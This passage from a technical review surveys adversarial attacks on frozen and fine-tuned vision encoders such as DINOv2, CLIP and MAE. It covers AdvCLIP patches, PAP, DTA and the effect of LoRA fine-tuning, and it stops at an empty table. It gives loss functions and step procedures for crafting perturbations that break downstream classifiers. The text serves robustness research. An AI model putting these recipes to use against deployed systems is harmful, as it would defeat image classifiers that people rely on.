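The task-agnostic attacks raise the depth error only a quarter to a half as much as DepthPGD does. For segmentation, the task-agnostic and task-aware attacks are almost equal. Part of this difference arises because depth error can keep growing, while a segmentation score cannot fall below zero. Every attack in the table brings the segmentation score close to zero, so we can't tell from the table which would do more damage to a more robust model.

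The direction of the shift also matters. The simplest depth head multiplies the numbers in a patch's vector by fixed weights w and adds them up, so a shift d in the vector changes the predicted depth by w · d. Movement perpendicular to w has no effect on the depth, whereas in a classifier it could still raise a rival class's score.

Comparing against DepthPGD may underestimate how much damage an attacker gives up by not knowing the task. Belousov and colleagues attacked the depth predictions of a DINOv2 ViT-S directly, with a budget of only 3/255, and raised the error from 0.55 to 6.41. They used 50 smaller steps and a different head, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker who knows the task can do far more damage than DepthPGD did.

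### Larger and newer encoders

Larger encoders are sometimes harder to attack, but size alone is never enough to protect a downstream model. In Pulfer and colleagues' retrieval test, precision on easy queries fell to 7.4% for the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G, which has over a billion weights, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the three smaller ones. Belousov and colleagues found that ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L all fell below 1.6% under each of three attacks.

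Pulfer and colleagues attribute the greater success of their attacks on small models to the smaller number of embedding dimensions. That fits the idea that a larger embedding has more directions in which a poorly aimed shift has little effect on the task. If this is the reason, size should help only against attackers who don't know the task. The EmbedAttack results partly support this. On STL10, EmbedAttack left a linear probe on ViT-S with 6% accuracy and one on ViT-B with 20%, but PGD on the full classifier left both with 0%. ViT-B also had a lower depth error than ViT-S under EmbedAttack, but a higher one under DepthPGD. However, Pulfer and colleagues' patch-token attack damaged segmentation more on ViT-B than on ViT-S.

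Larger encoders can even be less robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defended system that finds defects in pictures of products, and the version built on ViT-S resisted PGD better than those built on ViT-B and ViT-L. The paper suggests that deeper encoders amplify small changes in the input. This method also works best with ViT-S features on clean images, so the result may reflect the task as much as the encoder's size.

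DINOv2 looks more robust in *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen encoders. Against the DINOv2 detector, neither ordinary PGD nor the paper's own attack, which needs less knowledge of the detector, exceeded a success rate of 0.62. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features. But Pulfer et al. and Belousov et al. moved those features easily with small perturbation budgets, so the detector's training or the attack's settings are at least as likely to be the cause.

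No published study appears to have tested DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, against attacks of this kind. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports that models built on it were the best at finding manipulated regions in images after noise, blur or JPEG compression. Good results under such distortions don't predict resistance to an attacker. Pulfer and colleagues' DINOv2 classifier kept 95.8% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 94.5% after blurring, but a task-aware perturbation at 40 decibels reduced its accuracy to zero.

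## Attacks on contrastive image-text encoders and the classifiers built on them

CLIP embeds images and written descriptions in one shared space, so a developer can build a classifier from a list of class names, whereas a classifier on DINOv2 needs a head trained on labelled images. The shared space also lets an attacker push an image's embedding away from its caption's embedding, as well as from the image's own clean embedding.

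### A classifier made from class names

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, describe the training loss, which for a batch of b pairs amounts to

−(1/2b) Σⱼ { log [ exp(sim(xⱼ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(xⱼ, tₖ)/τ) ] + log [ exp(sim(xⱼ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(xₖ, tⱼ)/τ) ] }

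Here xⱼ is the embedding of image j and tⱼ the embedding of its caption. This is SimCLR's loss with a caption in place of the second distorted copy. The first fraction compares each image with every caption in the batch, and the second compares each caption with every image.

A developer can then build a zero-shot classifier, which needs no training images of the classes. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the usual procedure.

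1. Put each class name into a sentence template, such as "a photo of a cat".
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder and scale the embedding to length 1.
3. Run the image through the image encoder and scale its embedding to length 1.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, and answer with the class whose similarity is highest.

The sentence embeddings act as the weight vectors of a linear head with no bias terms, so the margin condition for linear probes also applies here.

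For example, suppose each embedding has three numbers, and the cat sentence has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the dog sentence (0, 1, 0). A photograph of a cat has the embedding (0.30, 0.20, 0.93).

| Image embedding | Similarity to the clean image | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.20, 0.93), clean | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Cat |
| (0.30, 0.20, −0.93) | −0.74 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Cat |
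| (0.10, 0.20, 0.97) | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Dog |

An attacker who only wants to move the image far from its clean embedding would prefer the second row, even though it leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. An attacker who lowers the similarity to the caption would prefer the third. But captions describe more than the class, so pushing an image away from "a cat asleep on a blue sofa" may mostly remove the sofa from the embedding.

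### How AdvCLIP computes its patch

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same team as AdvEncoder, presents the first universal attack to use both of CLIP's encoders. The paper assumes the attacker has the public encoders and a dataset of images with matching texts, but doesn't know the pretraining data or the downstream task.

AdvCLIP makes a visible patch rather than a faint perturbation. The patch covers 3% of the image in the bottom right corner, which would be about 39 by 39 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. As in AdvEncoder, the attacker trains a generator to turn fixed random noise into the pattern, using batches of 16 images. AdvCLIP also uses the text encoder during training to embed the matching texts, and it adds a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell patched images from clean ones. The generator gets a lower loss when it fools the discriminator.

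The generator's loss is

L = 10 · L_adv + 5 · L_tpd + L_q + L_gan

L_q, the size of the change to the image, and L_gan, the discriminator's term, keep the patch inconspicuous. The other two terms optimize it for the attack.

L_adv is the sum of two contrastive terms. One is AdvEncoder's term, which makes a patched image less similar to its clean version than to other clean images. The other does the same with texts:

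L_at = log [ exp(sim(g(x̃ᵢ), tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(g(x̃ᵢ), tⱼ)/τ) ]

Here x̃ᵢ is the patched image, g is the image encoder and tᵢ is the embedding of the matching text. Lowering L_at pushes the image's embedding away from its own text and towards the texts of other images. Zhou and colleagues include this term because an image whose embedding has moved away from other images of its class may still be closest to its original text.

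L_tpd, the topology term, disturbs the pattern of neighbours within a batch. For each image j, the program gives every other image i a weight that is larger the closer i is to j:

p(i|j) = (2 − (dᵢⱼ − ρⱼ)) / Σₖ (2 − (dₖⱼ − ρⱼ))

In this formula, d is the cosine distance between two embeddings, and ρⱼ is the distance from j to its nearest neighbour. If j has two neighbours at distances 0.2 and 1.0, their weights are 0.625 and 0.375. The generator is trained to make the weights of the patched images as different as possible, measured by cross-entropy, from those of the clean images and from those of the texts. If the attack swapped the two distances in the example, the weights would swap too, and the cross-entropy would rise from 0.66 to 0.79.

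In an ablation on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, L_adv alone gave a weak attack on retrieval, while L_adv and L_tpd together worked well. Both terms contain an image part and a text part. Zhou and colleagues never removed the text parts alone, so the ablation doesn't test whether pushing images away from their texts helps.

### AdvCLIP against retrieval systems

In image-text retrieval, a user searches for texts with an image or for images with a text. Zhou and colleagues measured how much the patch lowered mean average precision, in points, but did not report the clean scores. They attacked five CLIP encoders, using each of four datasets as the attacker's dataset and each of the same four as the downstream dataset. The table gives each encoder's average over these 16 combinations.

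| CLIP image encoder | Points lost, image queries | Points lost, text queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40 | 31 |
| ResNet-101 | 32 | 15 |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 65 | 53 |
| ViT-L/14 | 50 | 28 |

The attack degraded text queries less than image queries with every encoder, probably because all the images carry the same patch. If the patch added the same vector d to every image embedding, searching with an image would change the score of each stored text t by t · d, which differs from text to text, so the ranking could change completely. Searching with a text would change every stored image's score by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same. A real patch doesn't shift every image identically, so text queries also fail, but less often.

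A patch computed on the victim's own dataset was sometimes weaker than one computed on a different dataset. Against the ResNet-50 encoder on Pascal-Sentence, a patch computed on Pascal-Sentence removed 31 points on average, while one computed on the larger NUS-WIDE dataset removed 63.

Zhou and colleagues also compared AdvCLIP with older attacks on two encoders and two datasets. AdvCLIP lowered accuracy by 44 to 67 points, while PAP and other universal attacks lowered it by at most 20 points and often by fewer than 5. Those older attacks used faint patterns, so the fairest comparison is with an older adversarial patch, which lowered accuracy by 9 to 30 points.

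### AdvCLIP against linear probes

For classification, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear layer on the frozen image encoders. The table shows the average drop in accuracy over the five encoders, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest drops in brackets.

| Downstream dataset | Patch computed on NUS-WIDE | Patch computed on XmediaNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 63 (35–83) | 59 (41–70) |
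| STL10 | 58 (12–96) | 50 (21–78) |
| GTSRB | 70 (62–80) | 74 (64–82) |
| ImageNet | 72 (44–89) | 72 (50–89) |
| NUS-WIDE | 49 (30–73) | 56 (53–62) |
| Pascal-Sentence | 51 (34–72) | 51 (30–62) |
| Wikipedia | 43 (32–60) | 40 (31–57) |
| XmediaNet | 73 (48–90) | 79 (57–92) |

Both patches lowered accuracy by about 60 points on average, so a linear probe on a frozen CLIP encoder is clearly vulnerable to a visible patch. The effect on individual encoders varied much more between patches. On STL10, the NUS-WIDE patch lowered the ViT-B/16 probe's accuracy by 96 points, while the XmediaNet patch lowered it by only 21. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the retrieval tests that transformers are easier to attack than ResNets, but in the classification tests the ViT-B/16 probes lost the most accuracy under the NUS-WIDE patch and the least under the XmediaNet patch.

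Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. A drop of 96 points on STL10 leaves less than 5% accuracy. Pushing every image into one of the ten classes would still leave 10%, so a single patch would have to push most images out of their own class without pushing them all into the same one. Zhou and colleagues also report the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong, which implies an average clean accuracy on traffic signs of 79% in the tests with one patch and 88% in the tests with the other, although the patch cannot affect clean accuracy. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

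### Whether captions help the attacker

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced GLA, an attack on CLIP that does not use text, in *Downstream Task-agnostic Transferable Attacks on Language-Image Pre-training Models*. GLA randomly crops and resizes both the whole image and local patches of it, then lowers the cosine similarity between the intermediate features of the attacked and clean versions. The crops force the perturbation to work at many positions and sizes, so it depends less on the details of one model. Lv and colleagues report better results than other strong attacks on three CLIP image encoders and three downstream tasks. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) also use only the image encoder to attack tasks such as segmentation and captioning. They argue that cosine similarity suits CLIP because its training compares the directions of embeddings and not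 their lengths.

The best direct evidence on the value of captions comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested universal perturbations with a budget of 12/255. They compared an image-only attack, whose loss is the cosine similarity between an attacked image and its clean version, with two attacks designed for image-text encoders, ETU (*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, 2024) and C-PGC (*One Perturbation is Enough*, 2024). The table shows the relative loss of accuracy, averaged over nine victim encoders and, in the zero-shot column, also over eight datasets.

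| Perturbation | Encoders used to compute it | Zero-shot classification | Finding a text with an image | Finding an image with a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only loss | 1 | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| ETU, best version | 1 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| C-PGC, best version | 1 | 52% | 44% | 36% |
| Image-only loss | 16 | 69% | 64% | 59% |
| ETU's loss | 16 | 48% | 42% | 32% |

With one encoder, the attacks designed for image-text models beat the image-only loss by at most a few points, and ETU was slightly worse than it on retrieval. With 16 encoders, the image-only loss did far better than ETU's loss. This suggests that captions add little to a universal attack when the victim uses a different CLIP-type encoder. The results are weaker evidence about an attacker who has the victim's exact encoder, which is the usual case when a developer builds on a public one.

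On that easier problem, both specialised attacks are very strong against retrieval when the attacker has the target model. When the attacker computed the pattern on CLIP's vision transformer and attacked the same model, *One Perturbation is Enough* reports success rates of 91% to 94% for ETU and 95% to 96% for C-PGC. Against four image-text models that are not CLIP, the rates were 11% to 36%. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) computed universal patches and perturbations from only 1,000 captioned images, and they worked on a different dataset.

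Captions may be more useful for per-image attacks, because the attacker can use the attacked image's own text. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, raised the success rate of retrieval attacks that transfer between two image-text models by 10 to 30 points over earlier methods. They credit guidance from the paired texts, but they compared whole methods, so the gain may come partly from other changes.

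Some attacks alter the text too. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, published in 2026, combines a universal image perturbation with a word inserted into every sentence. Its listed limitations are that readers can notice the word and that transfer is weak at small budgets. Attackers can change the text in retrieval, where users write the captions or queries, but in a zero-shot classifier the developer writes the sentences.

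### The four kinds of downstream model

There are extensive published results on attacks against CLIP zero-shot classifiers and linear probes, but almost none on attacks against CLIP classifiers that use learned prompts or ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Downstream model | What the developer trains | What the attacker can compute exactly | Tests of the attacks in this section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | Nothing | The image embedding, and the head if the attacker knows the sentences | Many, mostly with a different victim encoder |
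| Linear probe | One linear layer | The image embedding | AdvCLIP on five encoders and eight datasets |
| Learned prompt | Vectors that replace the words of the template | The image embedding | None |
| Fully fine-tuned model | All the image encoder's weights and a head | Neither | None with ordinary fine-tuning |

#### Zero-shot classifiers

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest tests of zero-shot classifiers. The most effective of their faint perturbations, computed with a pool of 64 public encoders, cut accuracy by 88% on CIFAR10, 89% on traffic signs, 63% on ImageNet and 57% on STL10. None of the nine victim encoders was in the pool, so an attacker with the victim's own encoder could probably reduce accuracy further.

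AdvCLIP did very badly in the same comparison, causing an average relative loss of only about 3%. The attacker had computed the pattern on at most one of the nine victim encoders, so this result mainly measures transfer between encoders. Huang and colleagues may also have run AdvCLIP as a faint perturbation instead of a patch. Either way, its large effect on linear probes isn't a reliable guide to its effect on zero-shot classifiers built on other encoders.

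The attack in *XSPA* (2026) changes only the pixels along a thin X across the image. It left four CLIP-type encoders with zero-shot accuracies between 30% and 64%.

#### SigLIP

SigLIP is Google's variant of CLIP. It is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, whereas CLIP's training compares each image with all the captions in a batch. A zero-shot classifier built on SigLIP still picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image, so the margin condition is the same.

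Huang and colleagues' nine victims included a SigLIP ViT-B/16, and their attack beat all the older universal attacks on every victim. Their pool of 64 encoders contained a different, larger SigLIP model, which may have helped. So SigLIP isn't immune, but none of these studies computed a perturbation on a SigLIP encoder and tested it on a linear probe or a learned prompt built on the same encoder. The closest evidence is Pulfer and colleagues' attack on PaliGemma, which shifted SigLIP's output and degraded PaliGemma's captions and answers.

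#### Learned prompts

Learned prompts replace the words "a photo of a" with vectors that the developer trains on a few labelled images. Both encoders stay frozen, so only the sentence embeddings differ from those of an ordinary zero-shot classifier. In theory, the attacks should transfer about as well as they do to linear probes, but this prediction is untested. It also doesn't cover methods that insert trained vectors into the image encoder, because those change the image embedding.

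#### Fully fine-tuned models

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out full fine-tuning, arguing that users don't need to fine-tune CLIP because it performs well zero-shot and is expensive to train. This is a reasonable guess about some users, but it isn't evidence that the attack still works after fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues attacked fully fine-tuned models, but built them on MAE, DINO and AugReg encoders. The only fine-tuned CLIP classifiers that Huang and colleagues attacked had been adversarially trained, which makes encoders harder to attack.

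*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu et al., 2025) describes attack transfer from the original CLIP to fine-tuned or adapted versions as underexplored for tasks that label regions of an image. For ordinary classifiers, the best available evidence comes from results on other encoders.

### Guessing the class names

An attacker who knows the class names of a zero-shot classifier can rebuild its head, because the text encoder is public and OpenAI has published standard templates. The attacker can then run PGD on the complete classifier, using the kind of loss that *ATAC* (2025) describes for an attacker with full access to the model, though this attack is no longer downstream-agnostic.

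An approximate guess may be enough. Suppose the attacker guesses "automobile" where the developer wrote "car". Let t be the developer's sentence embeddings and s the attacker's guesses, all of length 1. If the attacked image scores higher for class j than for class i by κ on the attacker's copy, then on the real classifier class j beats class i by at least

κ − ‖tᵢ − sᵢ‖ − ‖tⱼ − sⱼ‖

A guess with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the real sentence is 0.32 away from it. The attacker would need a lead of more than 0.63 to be certain of success in the worst case, which is large given that the clean scores in the earlier example differed by only 0.10. But in an embedding of 512 numbers, an error of 0.32 in a random direction would typically change a score by only about 0.014. Guessing synonyms should therefore work well, provided that class j is on the developer's list.

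If the classifier's list of labels contains neither the guessed rival class nor anything similar, the image may keep its original label. An attacker can reduce this risk by pushing the image away from its own class instead of towards a rival. In a per-image attack, the attacker can see that the picture shows a cat, so they don't have to guess its class.

Researchers have mostly not measured how much more accuracy the victim would lose if the attacker knew the class names. For per-image attacks on frozen encoders, the names may add little. Silva and colleagues' attack without labels came within 3 points of PGD with the correct labels, although their victims were not zero-shot CLIP classifiers. Universal perturbations leave more room for improvement, especially on datasets such as STL10. If the victim is a linear probe, an attacker with the names would know the task but not the weights, which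 the developer trained on images. The attacker could collect pictures of the guessed classes and train a similar probe, but none of these papers tests that.

Class names may also help an attacker choose between several saved perturbations, such as Ban and Dong's four. The attacker can build a zero-shot classifier from a list of likely names, as a stand-in for the unknown classifier, and test the perturbations on that stand-in.

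Huang and colleagues' results show that the labels a classifier gives to perturbed images depend strongly on its class list. When they added a universal perturbation to every image, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP labelled 88% of CIFAR10 images "ship" and 99% of CIFAR-100 images "ray". The most common labels were cheese plate, grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake on Food, and cheese factory on a set of scenes. The perturbation looks like buildings to people, but the encoder apparently places it near cheese. On ImageNet, the most common label was "jay", given to only 18% of the images. The attacker had not targeted any of these labels, but someone who knew the class names could have predicted them with the public encoders before attacking.

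## Attacks on models whose encoder has been fine-tuned

A perturbation computed on a public encoder must still work after the developer fine-tunes the weights. In published tests, the effect ranges from almost none to raising the fine-tuned classifier's error rate to the level of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

### A first attempt through the output scores

The early attack by Huan and colleagues on fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers adjusts each image in ten small steps. If t(x) stands for one of the public classifier's scores and x′ for the attacked image, each step raises

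Σ ( |t(x)| · t(x) / t(x′) )²

where the sum runs over the classes. Each term equals t(x)⁴ / t(x′)², so it grows as the attacked score shrinks towards zero. At the start, a score of 10 contributes 100 to the sum and a score of 1 contributes 1. The attack therefore mostly erases the public classifier's largest scores.

On average, the perturbations changed 26% of the victim's predictions when the attacker computed them on the public network the victim was fine-tuned from, and 15% when the attacker used one of the other three networks. Using the victim's starting weights evidently helps the attacker, but the output scores are a poor target, because a developer with new classes discards the layer that produces those scores. Later attacks target layers inside the encoder.

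### PAP and the first layer

Ban and Dong first measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights in each layer of three encoders, two ResNets trained with SimCLRv2 and a vision transformer trained with MAE. The weights changed most in the layers closest to the output and least in those closest to the image. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful in any dataset, while late layers respond to particular kinds of object.

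PAP therefore targets the first layer. The basic version finds one pattern δ that minimizes

L = −E ‖f₁(x + δ)‖²

Here f₁(x + δ) is the first layer's output for an ImageNet image with the pattern added, the squared double bars denote the sum of the squares of its entries, and E is the average over images. If the first layer outputs (1, 2, 0) for an image, the sum is 5. A pattern that changes the output to (3, 4, 0) raises the sum to 25. The loss rewards strong activations and contains no clean image, label or embedding.

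Ban and Dong illustrate the effect with a model fine-tuned to recognize cars. On a clean picture, its early features pick out tyres and lamps. Adding the pattern raises all the activations, which hides these features.

The first layer of a ResNet is a convolution, which is linear, so before any nonlinear step its output for x + δ is its output for x plus its output for δ. The second term is the same for every image, which probably explains why one pattern can disturb the early features of unrelated images.

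#### Adding noise images

The brightness and contrast of a developer's images may differ from ImageNet's, and a pattern optimized on ImageNet alone may depend on ImageNet's values. Ban and Dong therefore add a second term:

L = −E [ ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² + λ ‖f₁(n + δ)‖² ]

The image n is random noise. For each noise image, the program draws a mean between 0.4 and 0.6 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1, where black is 0 and white is 1.

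The noise raised the average error rate across the ten downstream datasets from 66.95% to 72.20% for the ResNet-101, from 71.16% to 77.80% for the ResNet-50 and from 94.00% to 95.30% for the MAE transformer. Noise with ImageNet's fixed mean and standard deviation worked less well than no noise for the ResNet-50. On the ResNet-101, the best mixture of photographs and noise beat noise alone by only 1.52 points. An attacker without the encoder's pretraining images might therefore do almost as well, though Ban and Dong don't draw that conclusion.

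#### Results on ten downstream datasets

The datasets include images of cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds and house numbers, as well as CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. The table shows average error rates with a budget of 0.05. The best older attack varies by row.

| Encoder | No attack | Best older universal attack | PAP with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
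| SimCLRv2, ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 59.3% | 72.2% |
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | Not reported | 54.3% | 59.7% |
| MAE, ViT-base | 12.3% | 77.7% | 95.3% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Not reported | 89.1% | 93.6% |

As a control, Ban and Dong added 0.05 to every pixel, which brightens the image evenly. The error rates for the two SimCLRv2 encoders and the MAE encoder stayed within about 0.2 points of their clean values. The damage therefore comes from the pattern of the perturbation, not its size.

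The last row is rare evidence about fully fine-tuned CLIP models, but it is hard to interpret. All eleven attacks in that experiment, including very simple ones, averaged above 73%. Either the fine-tuned models were unusually fragile or they also misclassified many clean images, and we can't tell which without their clean accuracies.

The results for individual datasets are less reliable than the averages, because some column headings in the published tables appear to be in the wrong order. Two tables report the same ResNet-50 run, but the first gives 69.39% for aircraft, 95.02% for birds and 85.05% for house numbers, while the second gives 95.02%, 85.05% and 69.39%, respectively. In the CLIP table, eight of the eleven attacks have an error rate of exactly 80.41% under the heading CIFAR100. A house-number classifier that labels every image as a 1 would have this error rate, since 5,099 of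 the 26,032 test images in SVHN show a 1.

The MAE results have the same problem. Ban and Dong report 98.96% on STL10, where giving every image the same label would produce only 90%. The figure probably belongs to a dataset with many more classes, but putting the columns in the wrong order wouldn't change the average over all ten columns.

#### Does the first layer matter for the reason given?

Two experiments support the choice of an early layer. Ban and Dong divided each network into five blocks and attacked each one. On the ten downstream datasets, the earlier the block, the more successful the attack, while on ImageNet attacking the middle blocks worked best. For the ResNet-50, they also added the activations of the three later blocks to the loss. The average error rate was 72.64% without these blocks, 71.48% when they had ten times the weight of the early ones, and 62.44% when they had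 a hundred times the weight.

Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They define gradient alignment as the average cosine similarity between the gradients that different images produce during the attack. A high value means that different images would change the pattern in much the same way, which should help it work on unfamiliar data. On the ResNet-101, PAP's basic version has an alignment of 0.61, compared with 0.002 for the classic universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The classic attack fooled the public model on 88% of ImageNet images but caused an error rate of only 44% on the downstream datasets. PAP fooled the public model on 37% of the images and caused a downstream error rate of 67%.

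But the rule fails for the other attacks in the same comparison. A momentum version of the classic attack has the lowest alignment, 0.0008, but the second-best downstream result, 59%, behind PAP. On the MAE transformer, the older attack SSP has nearly the same alignment as PAP (0.13 against 0.14) but a much lower error rate (53% against 94%). Gradient alignment may help explain PAP's success on ResNets, but it doesn't predict which attacks still work after fine-tuning.

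In a test on STL10, longer fine-tuning made the attack more effective, even though the weights had more time to change. After 5 epochs (passes through the training images), the model classified 95.38% of clean images and 55.02% of attacked images correctly. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. Stopping early would have kept far more robustness here with little loss of clean accuracy. Ban and Dong ran each experiment only once, so this may not hold for other models.

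### How DTA finds a layer to attack

PAP always starts from the first layer. Zheng and colleagues found that the best layer depends on how the encoder was pretrained, so DTA chooses the layers separately for every image. Its loss is the average token cosine similarity at layer k:

Sₖ = (1/|T|) Σₜ cos( fₖ(x)ₜ , fₖ(x′)ₜ )

Here fₖ(x)ₜ is token t after layer k, and |T| is the number of tokens, 197 in a typical vision transformer. The attack lowers Sₖ, which turns the tokens of the attacked image x′ away from those of the clean image x.

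Computing the cosine similarity for each token and then averaging keeps long tokens from dominating the result. Suppose an image has two tokens, (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack reverses the second. The token average is 0, halfway between a perfect match and a complete reversal. If the tokens were joined into one vector, the cosine similarity would still be 0.98, because the first token is much longer than the second. Zheng and colleagues also argue that a joined vector, with 151,296 numbers, has so many dimensions that the similarities of different images converge to the same value. In their tests, the token average was slightly better than the joined version in most cases.

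The attack on one image has up to three stages, each starting from the original image plus fresh random noise.

1. Take three gradient steps that lower the similarity at the first layer.
2. If the first layer's similarity is now below 0.25, use this image and stop.
3. Otherwise, start again and take 20 steps that lower the combined similarity of all layers from one third of the way through the network to the end. In a 12-layer transformer, these are layers 4 to 12.
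4. Pick the four of these layers whose similarity fell lowest.
5. Start again and take 20 steps that lower the similarity at those four layers together.

The attack needs at most 43 steps, so it takes little enough computation to run on a single photograph. Each first-stage step is 0.05, larger than the perturbation limit of 10/255 (about 0.039), so most pixel values reach the edge of the permitted range after one step.

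The threshold of 0.25 controls how often the attack stops at the first layer. At 0, the attack would almost always continue to the deeper layers, and at 1 it would almost always stop at the first. The success rate was highest at about 0.2 for every downstream dataset tested.

#### The best layer differs between encoders

When Zheng and colleagues attacked one layer at a time, the similarity fell lowest in layers 1 to 3 of the MAE encoder, layers 7 to 9 of the DINO encoder, and layers 11 and 12 of the AugReg encoder. They suggest that MAE depends more on its early layers because it learns to reconstruct missing patches, while DINO and AugReg learn to group images by content in later layers.

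The automatic choice of layers matters less than this suggests. Attacking all layers at once worked about as well as DTA for DINO and AugReg. It was clearly worse only for MAE, where the attacker can target the first layer instead.

Zheng and colleagues also claim that low similarity on the public encoder predicts success against the fine-tuned model. In their test, the error rate rose whenever similarity fell, whichever layer they attacked. If this holds generally, an attacker can compare candidate perturbations without access to the victim model. The test covered three encoders but only one downstream dataset, CIFAR10.

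To find the reason, they then passed the same images through the public and fine-tuned encoders and compared the tokens after layer 8. The tokens were more similar for attacked images than for clean ones, so fine-tuning had changed the response to clean images while largely preserving the response to attacked ones. The similarity was even greater for models with LoRA or AdaptFormer.

### DTA and PAP after three kinds of fine-tuning

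The main experiment used ViT-base encoders from three pretraining methods, the same ten downstream datasets as PAP, and a perturbation budget of 10/255. Zheng and colleagues also ran NRDM, a 2018 attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image by pushing the features of one fixed layer away from their clean values. The table shows average error rates, with the same models' average clean error in the "No attack" column.

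| Fine-tuning | Encoder | No attack | PAP | NRDM | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | AugReg | 13.4% | 34.4% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| Full | MAE | 17.6% | 94.7% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| Full | DINO | 11.7% | 23.0% | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| **Full** | **All three** | **14.2%** | **50.7%** | **82.5%** | **93.1%** |
| LoRA | AugReg | 15.8% | 45.6% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| LoRA | MAE | 13.7% | 95.4% | 73.0% | 95.6% |
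| LoRA | DINO | 13.1% | 48.7% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| **LoRA** | **All three** | **14.2%** | **63.2%** | **85.8%** | **95.2%** |
| AdaptFormer | AugReg | 18.1% | 47.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| AdaptFormer | MAE | 14.9% | 95.0% | 90.4% | 94.9% |
| AdaptFormer | DINO | 15.3% | 56.7% | 94.6% | 95.9% |
| **AdaptFormer** | **All three** | **16.1%** | **66.5%** | **92.5%** | **95.3%** |

On the MAE encoder, PAP's single pattern did as much damage as DTA, which crafts a separate perturbation for each image. On the other two encoders, PAP did far less damage than DTA. MAE's was the only transformer Ban and Dong tested, so their 95% result comes from the transformer on which their method works best. The MAE case still matters in practice because developers have good reason to fine-tune MAE encoders.

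PAP's failure on DINO also shows a gap in the argument for attacking the first layer. Even if the early weights survive fine-tuning, the network will still classify the image correctly when its later layers suppress the strong early activations before they reach the embedding.

Most of DTA's lead over PAP on DINO and AugReg comes from computing a perturbation for each image. NRDM also does this, using a simple loss at one layer, and reached 82.5% after full fine-tuning, compared with 50.7% for PAP. DTA's average lead over NRDM was 11 points after full fine-tuning, 9 with LoRA and 3 with AdaptFormer. The gap was largest, at 23 points, after full fine-tuning of the MAE encoder, because Zheng and colleagues applied NRDM at layer 8 and MAE's vulnerable layers are early.

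#### Is parameter-efficient fine-tuning riskier?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that LoRA and AdaptFormer leave models more exposed than full fine-tuning does, because the public weights stay in place. DTA's averages differ by only about two points, but they are so close to the ceiling of about 96% that there is little room for a difference. PAP's results are better evidence. The average error rate under PAP was 12 points higher for LoRA models than for fully fine-tuned ones, although both groups had the same clean error of 14.2%.

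The clearest case is the DINO encoder on SVHN. The table shows the error rates.

| Fine-tuning of DINO for SVHN | No attack | PAP | NRDM | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.7% | 5.4% | 13.7% | 37.1% |
| LoRA | 3.0% | 87.4% | 62.6% | 78.0% |
| AdaptFormer | 3.7% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 90.3% |

All three rows use the same encoder, images and attacks, and their clean accuracies are almost equal. Full fine-tuning nearly removed the vulnerability to PAP. With LoRA, PAP beat DTA, although DTA uses each image to compute its perturbation.

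CIFAR10 shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. On the DINO models, DTA's error rate was 74.8% after full fine-tuning but about 90% with LoRA or AdaptFormer. PAP's was 8.4% after full fine-tuning, 60.4% with LoRA and 68.8% with AdaptFormer. So although DTA averages 93.1%, full fine-tuning gives the developer useful protection for a few combinations of encoder and dataset.

It isn't clear why SVHN is the hard case. The number of training images doesn't seem to explain it, though more images might move the weights farther from their public values. SVHN has about 73,000 and Food has about 76,000, yet DTA reached 98.9% on Food with the same DINO encoder. House numbers look very different from ImageNet photographs, which may force the encoder to change more, but the dataset alone doesn't explain the result, because DTA reached 89.9% on SVHN with the AugReg encoder and 84.3% with the MAE encoder.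 Zheng and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved in each model, which would help test these explanations.

### Larger transformers

When Zheng and colleagues compared network sizes, DTA's average error rate fell to 75.25% on ViT-Large. The table includes two sets of ViT-base results. One set is from that comparison, where the PAP figures appear to come from a DINO model. The other is from the main experiment, which reports results for AugReg on the same four datasets.

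| Network | PAP | NRDM | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|
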